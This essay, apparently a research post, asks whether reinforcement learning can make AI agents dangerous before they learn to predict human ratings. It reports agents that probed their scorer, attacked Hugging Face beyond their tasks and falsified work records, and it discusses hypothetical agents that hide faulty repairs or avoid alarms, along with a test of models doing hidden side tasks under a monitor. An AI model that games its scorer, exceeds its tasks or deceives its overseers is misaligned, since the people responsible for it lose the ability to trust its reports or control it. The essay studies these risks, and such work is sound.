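Hardly any of these studies isolates heavy reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. "Post-trained" usually covers several stages. The OLMo-2 comparison does separate them, but it used invented proportions instead of human ratings. To test the effect directly, researchers could save copies of one model throughout a long run of reinforcement learning on programming tasks, ask each copy to forecast the same human ratings, and train a readout on each copy with a few hundred labels. If the copies' own forecasts got worse while the readouts stayed accurate,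 the model would still have the knowledge, but its forecasts wouldn't reflect it. If the readouts got worse too, at least some of the knowledge would probably be gone.

### Learning to predict the scorer

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to predict whatever assigns its reward. If a program bases the reward only on ten tests, a model that learns this can earn the full reward with less effort. This is close to the worry that an AI might aim for high ratings, except that here software often does the rating.

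One sign of such learning is evaluation awareness, or recognising that a situation is a test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that checks AI systems for deception, reported that its rate rose from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental training run. The rate could rise because a model recognises tests more accurately or because it labels more situations as tests, and only a comparison with ordinary use can separate the two explanations. Recognising a test is also different from identifying what earns a high score.

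A much larger example came in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit security flaws in software. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them managed to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the scorer worked, and less to steal the answers.

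Despite this effort, the agents were wrong about an important part of the scorer. They believed it would read the records of their work and disqualify any agent that had reached the answer in an unintended way. Many therefore looked for ways to falsify their records, although OpenAI hadn't built such a check, as far as METR could tell.

The imaginary reviewer objected to roughly what a human reviewer would, so the agents could apparently predict disapproval of cheating. METR also found that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks. They still knew what people would disapprove of, and they used some of that knowledge to decide what to hide, as Byrnes would expect of ruthless agents.

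It isn't clear that reinforcement learning taught the agents to do this. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of such incidents to examine whether particular reinforcement learning runs encouraged the misbehaviour. The agents were built on language models and could have learned about examiners and cheats from human text. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent trained from scratch would predict people.

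### From a program's score to a person's rating

A program's score and a person's rating often agree, so skill at predicting one can easily be mistaken for skill at predicting the other. Suppose a model proposes 100 software repairs. For 80 of them, the program's score matches the person's rating. The other 20 pass the tests, but the person objects, perhaps because the model rewrote a test. A model that predicts the program's score perfectly, and uses the same prediction for the person's rating, will be right about the person 80% of the time but wrong about all 20 disagreements, which matter most for safety.

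Researchers looking for transfer should therefore focus on cases where the scorer and a person would give different ratings. They could train two copies of a language model on the same programming tasks. One copy's scorer would have fixed quirks, such as ignoring how long a program takes to run. The other's would have quirks that changed at random, so the model could not learn a stable pattern from them. Both copies would then predict people's ratings of new repairs.

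If the copy with the predictable scorer forecast the disputed cases better, learning about a program would have helped it predict people. If it did worse, it had probably learned to expect people to approve of whatever the program passes. The researchers could also give both copies a few ratings from someone with unusual tastes and see which one learned those tastes from fewer examples. A copy with more general skill at working out what a judge wants should need fewer, even if neither copy could guess the person's tastes in advance.

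## Whether dangerous capabilities now arrive sooner

Reinforcement learning could make a language model dangerous before it is good at predicting human ratings, even if the training leaves the model's knowledge of people intact. In 2020, a reward model trained by Stiennon and colleagues predicted labelers' choices between news summaries about as well as another labeler would. In 2023, Barnett thought GPT-4 was approaching an average person's reliability at telling good outcomes from bad. The most serious reports of dangerous abilities in language models came later, in 2026.

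### What developers and testers reported

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of cybersecurity ability. A model is at the High level if it removes a bottleneck that limits how many attacks people can carry out, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or by automating the search for useful security flaws and ways to exploit them. A model is at the Critical level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention. It is also Critical if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets given only a broad goal.

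OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, according to its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*. It did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model met the definition. On August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it couldn't rule out the Critical level for a model called Astra. By September 1 it had concluded that Astra was at that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests in which the model found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the underlying computer when the browser opened a file.

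The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models from several developers. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a person 20 hours. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reported that a later copy of the same model had finished it in 6 of 10 attempts, and had finished a second simulation, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10.

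Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) defines CB-1 as the ability to significantly help someone with a basic technical background make known weapons. CB-2 is the ability to replace the rare expertise that a well-resourced team would need to design and deploy a new weapon. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

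Decisions about whether a model reaches CB-2 have become harder. In June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* called the decision on its Mythos 5 model "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), an outside assessment of a later version, agrees with Anthropic that the model probably falls short of CB-2. But it warns that the evidence may come from fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons.

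| Date | Source | Result | What the result leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Stiennon and colleagues | Reward model about as accurate as another labeler on news summaries | Ratings of dangerous plans |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | High level in cybersecurity for GPT‑5.3‑Codex, as a precaution | Definitive evidence |
| April 2026 | AISI | First complete run of a 32-step simulated attack | Defenders, and the initial break-in |
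| May 2026 | AISI | Complete runs of both simulated attacks | Defenders, and the initial break-in |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Critical level in cybersecurity for Astra | The steps from break-ins to irreversible harm |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | CB-1 but not CB-2 for Claude Opus 5.5 | The people who would make and use the weapon |

### How far these thresholds are from catastrophe

None of these results shows that a model could cause a catastrophe unaided. In AISI's simulations, the model started with access to the network, nobody tried to stop it, and it faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Anthropic's thresholds measure how much a model would help people, who would still have to make the weapon and release it.

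Astra's designation comes closest, because Astra can work without a person guiding each step. Even so, breaking into many computers isn't the same as doing harm from which humanity could not recover. The "severe harm" that OpenAI wants to prevent starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI separately studies whether a model can carry out a long attack alone, tricking people where necessary, and whether it can survive, resist shutdown and acquire resources. A model would probably need several of these abilities to cause a catastrophe by itself.

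The dates may also be too early or too late. A developer may designate a model as a precaution before it has the capability, and a test may miss a capability that better tools would reveal, which is why OpenAI treats any single test as a lower bound. The definitions change too. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a page from a service that tracks companies' policies, Anthropic's older wording of CB-2 was about assisting moderately resourced teams with expert support, while the newer wording requires a model to substitute for world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a model could plausibly meet the older description without meeting the newer one.

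If the dates are taken at face value, models could predict ratings of ordinary answers more than five years before OpenAI first rated a model High in cybersecurity. The gap is a little under five years for biological risk, which OpenAI rates separately. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that ChatGPT Agent reached the High level for biological risk in July 2025. These gaps support the historical version of the ordering claim, but they compare an easy rating task with very hard dangerous tasks. A fairer comparison would use people's ratings of an agent's plans for breaking into a network, but none of these sources shows when models could predict those ratings.

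The gap may also be closing faster. AISI estimates the longest cyber task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that a model can complete at least 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised that to 4.7 months. Going from one-hour to 12-hour tasks takes about 3.6 doublings, which is 29 months at the first rate and 17 at the second. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend. AISI doesn't know whether this is a lasting change, partly because only six of its tasks take eight hours or more.

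### How much of the rise comes from reinforcement learning

AISI measures the 4.7-month trend from late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Developers use reinforcement learning to train these models to work through a problem at length before answering, so the timing suggests that reinforcement learning contributed heavily to the trend.

Some jumps in capability also seem too quick for a new round of pretraining. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Axios reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on one in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. Three months is a short time to pretrain a large model, so training after pretraining is the more likely cause. But it's unclear from the scores alone whether the two models share a base model, and OpenAI partly credits models working for longer without help.

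The two copies of Mythos Preview make a better comparison because they are versions of one model. AISI concludes that capabilities can jump without a new release. But it doesn't say what training the later copy had received, and each copy made only ten attempts. If the copies were equally able, the later one would get at least six of their nine successes on the first simulation by chance about 18% of the time. The later copy's success on the second simulation makes a real improvement more likely.

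Training aimed at a particular skill probably matters too. SecurityBrief Asia (2026) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to identify software vulnerabilities. In *Claude Opus 5* (2026), AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks Opus 5 is weaker at cyberattacks and biological threats than its general ability would suggest, partly because Anthropic avoided the relevant training. Neither case shows how much of the effect comes from reinforcement learning, since developers can also add or remove material on a subject during pretraining.

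There is also evidence that pretraining contributes to language models' abilities. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes wrote in 2025 that these abilities came overwhelmingly from pretraining, with a small but growing contribution from reinforcement learning. METR's analysis found that OpenAI's base models have since been improving faster at predicting text.

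The question may not have a single answer, because the effect of each kind of training depends on the other. Suppose an old base model completes 4 steps of AISI's simulation and a new one completes 8. With the same reinforcement learning, the old one completes 12 and the new one 22, for a total rise of 18 steps. Reinforcement learning accounts for 8 of those steps (44%) if it comes first, and 14 (78%) if the better base model comes first. Even an experiment this small would require a developer to train four models, two of them only for comparison.

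Reinforcement learning also means a model could do harm earlier. In pretraining, a model only predicts text, but during reinforcement learning it may be running programs and using networks, so it could do harm before anyone releases it. OpenAI held back some of its larger reinforcement learning runs after its agents attacked Hugging Face, while it secured the training environment for those runs. It restarted a large one on August 28. If an agent can act while it learns, it could be too late if the agent only predicts human ratings well by the time it is released.

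### Which routes to catastrophe require predicting people

Some plans would work only if many people went along with them. Suppose an agent has to win over 20 officials, and misjudging any one of them exposes the plan. If the agent judges each official correctly 90% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it succeeds with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. At 99% accuracy, it succeeds about 82% of the time. Reward models matched human labelers far less than 99% of the time, even though the questions were of an easier kind.

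An agent that could plan manipulation on this scale would therefore already be good at predicting people. In particular, it would have to know what they would object to in order to hide it. For planned manipulation, the ordering claim is close to guaranteed however the agent was trained, though Byrnes's worry still applies.

Ordinary persuasion needs less of this skill. Conversations with language models can shift people's political opinions, but that is much easier than winning over 20 officials in secret. Some of the effect could come from arguments that work on most people, which wouldn't require the model to predict how a particular person would react.

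The guarantee isn't complete, because an agent can also find a trick by trial and error. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023), two philosophers, describe an agent that was supposed to grasp a ball but learned to hold its arm between the camera and the ball, which fooled the people judging it. An agent can learn this without knowing what a judge is. But this one had many attempts and its judges took no countermeasures, whereas people who noticed a failed attempt at something catastrophic would be on their guard. A program that tested millions of political messages and kept the ones people shared would be a more worrying exception, because each failure would barely hinder it.

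Developers' thresholds help least with manipulation. OpenAI once had a Critical level for persuasion, defined as the ability to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their interests. It removed the category in 2025 because it thought persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument unconvincing. Without that category, there is no designation for manipulation to compare with the cyber ones.

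Technical skills are different because they don't require a model to understand people. A browser flaw works the same way whether or not the attacker understands the browser's users. An agent could also learn to design molecules or improve training algorithms without learning what anyone thinks of the results. OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement, which amounts to fully automated AI research, doesn't require understanding people either.

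Using technical skills often involves dealing with people. Networks have staff who investigate alarms, and someone making a weapon has to obtain materials without arousing suspicion. The simulations that Mythos Preview completed have no such staff, so they mostly test the part of an attack that needs no knowledge of people. AISI plans to add active monitoring and incident response to future simulations.

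An AI agent could cause some disasters without persuading anyone or hiding anything. For example, an agent that controlled a power grid might cut off a region in winter because that was the quickest way to meet its target. It could learn to run the grid before or after it learned what people would think of a blackout, or it might never learn that. A language model in the same job would already have read about blackouts during pretraining.

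### Whether an agent could become broadly capable without human text

If agents trained from scratch always stay as narrow as AlphaZero, few will ever be dangerous. Silver and Sutton expect such agents to become much broader. In a passage Byrnes quotes, they argue that even one reward, pursued effectively enough, might produce general intelligence, because reaching a simple goal in a complicated world can take many skills. An agent rewarded only for a shop's profits would have to learn about stock, prices, machinery and customers. Byrnes agrees that powerful AI will probably learn mostly from experience.

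The best evidence for this view is that people invented farming and metalworking before anyone could read. Relying on text may also hold a learner back when it needs an idea that nobody has written down. One reader of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's essay suggested that if an agent built on a language model lacked a concept it needed, its developers might have to wait for people to invent the concept and write about it, which the reader thought would be too slow. An agent that learned from experience could in principle work out the concept itself.

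The strongest counterargument is that an agent without pretraining on text would struggle to get started. Suppose an untrained agent has a one in ten chance of guessing each of the 32 steps in an attack. If it receives reward only at the end, it succeeds on average once in 10³² attempts. If a simulator confirms each correct step, it needs about 320 guesses. Simulators can do this for attacks on programs and computer networks, but outside software, someone usually has to decide what the steps are. People who couldn't read also had large advantages over a neural network with random weights, since they had evolved brains and could learn from each other. Researchers have tried many alternatives to pretraining on text, and none has produced a system with abilities as broad as a language model's. Text is also cheap, so most developers have little reason to do without it.

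The doubters seem right about the next few years, at least for an agent as broad as a language model. But an agent can be dangerous without that breadth. Security testing has several of the features that made Go learnable from scratch. Each attempt takes few resources, and a program can immediately check whether it worked. An agent that understood only computer networks could do enormous damage, because hospitals, banks and power stations depend on them.

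### An agent that learns among people

Suppose a company trains an agent from random weights to run a chain of repair shops. The agent has robot arms, cameras and microphones, and its reward is the shops' profit. It never reads anything, but over several years it learns to talk from conversations with customers.

At first, the agent learns that people leave when the price is too high. Later it discovers that it can hide a bad repair and charge the full price. A few customers find out, come back angry and demand refunds, which reduces the agent's reward. The agent can learn from these visits that people object to hidden faults, but the visits may be few. If it hides 300 faults and customers discover one in twenty, it gets 15 complaints.

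The company could add a few hundred human judgements of described plans, which would give the agent far more information. The agent should learn from them quickly, because by this stage it would know what a customer is, what a repair is for and what it means to be cheated. To deceive suppliers, staff and safety inspectors all at once, it would have to predict each of them well, so rating prediction would probably come before dangerous manipulation. It would probably also come before dangerous technical skill, because an agent that fixes appliances would learn only slowly how to attack a power station.

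The agent has no human text, but it has plenty of human speech, which contains much of the same information. If it learned to predict ratings early, that would show that human text is unnecessary, but some kind of human data might still be essential.

### An agent that learns in simulators and code

Suppose a security company trains an agent from random weights on simulated networks. A program generates the machines and their software, and the agent earns reward by reaching a target machine. After a year, the agent can find previously unknown flaws in real software.

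The agent's training includes nothing about people, so it could only guess whether a hospital manager would object to switching off a particular machine. To the agent, a ventilator and a printer are both addresses on a network, and either might obstruct what it is trying to do. This agent would be dangerous before it could predict ratings at all, so the ordering claim would be false for it.

The agent's ignorance of people would protect them in some ways. It couldn't talk an employee into revealing a password, and it wouldn't know that it had operators to deceive. But it could still learn to avoid detection while training in the simulator. If setting off an alarm ends the attempt and reduces its reward, the agent learns to avoid alarms, even though it doesn't know that a person would respond to one.

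The company might also find it hard to monitor an agent that never learned to use words, because the agent would have no written reasoning for a monitor to read. Anthropic tested whether its models could secretly carry out a harmful side task while an automated monitor watched. When the monitor could read their reasoning, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 almost never succeeded. On one test where the monitor couldn't read the model's reasoning, Opus 5.5 succeeded 49% of the time.

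The company could still teach the agent to predict human ratings before connecting it to a real network. While the agent worked only on simulated networks, people could rate its actions, such as copying a file, deleting a backup or switching off a machine. They would have to tell it what each machine was for, or it couldn't learn why switching off a ventilator is worse than switching off most other machines. A language model could supply many of these descriptions and ratings. But the company would have to decide to add this training beforehand, because the agent could keep earning full reward without it.
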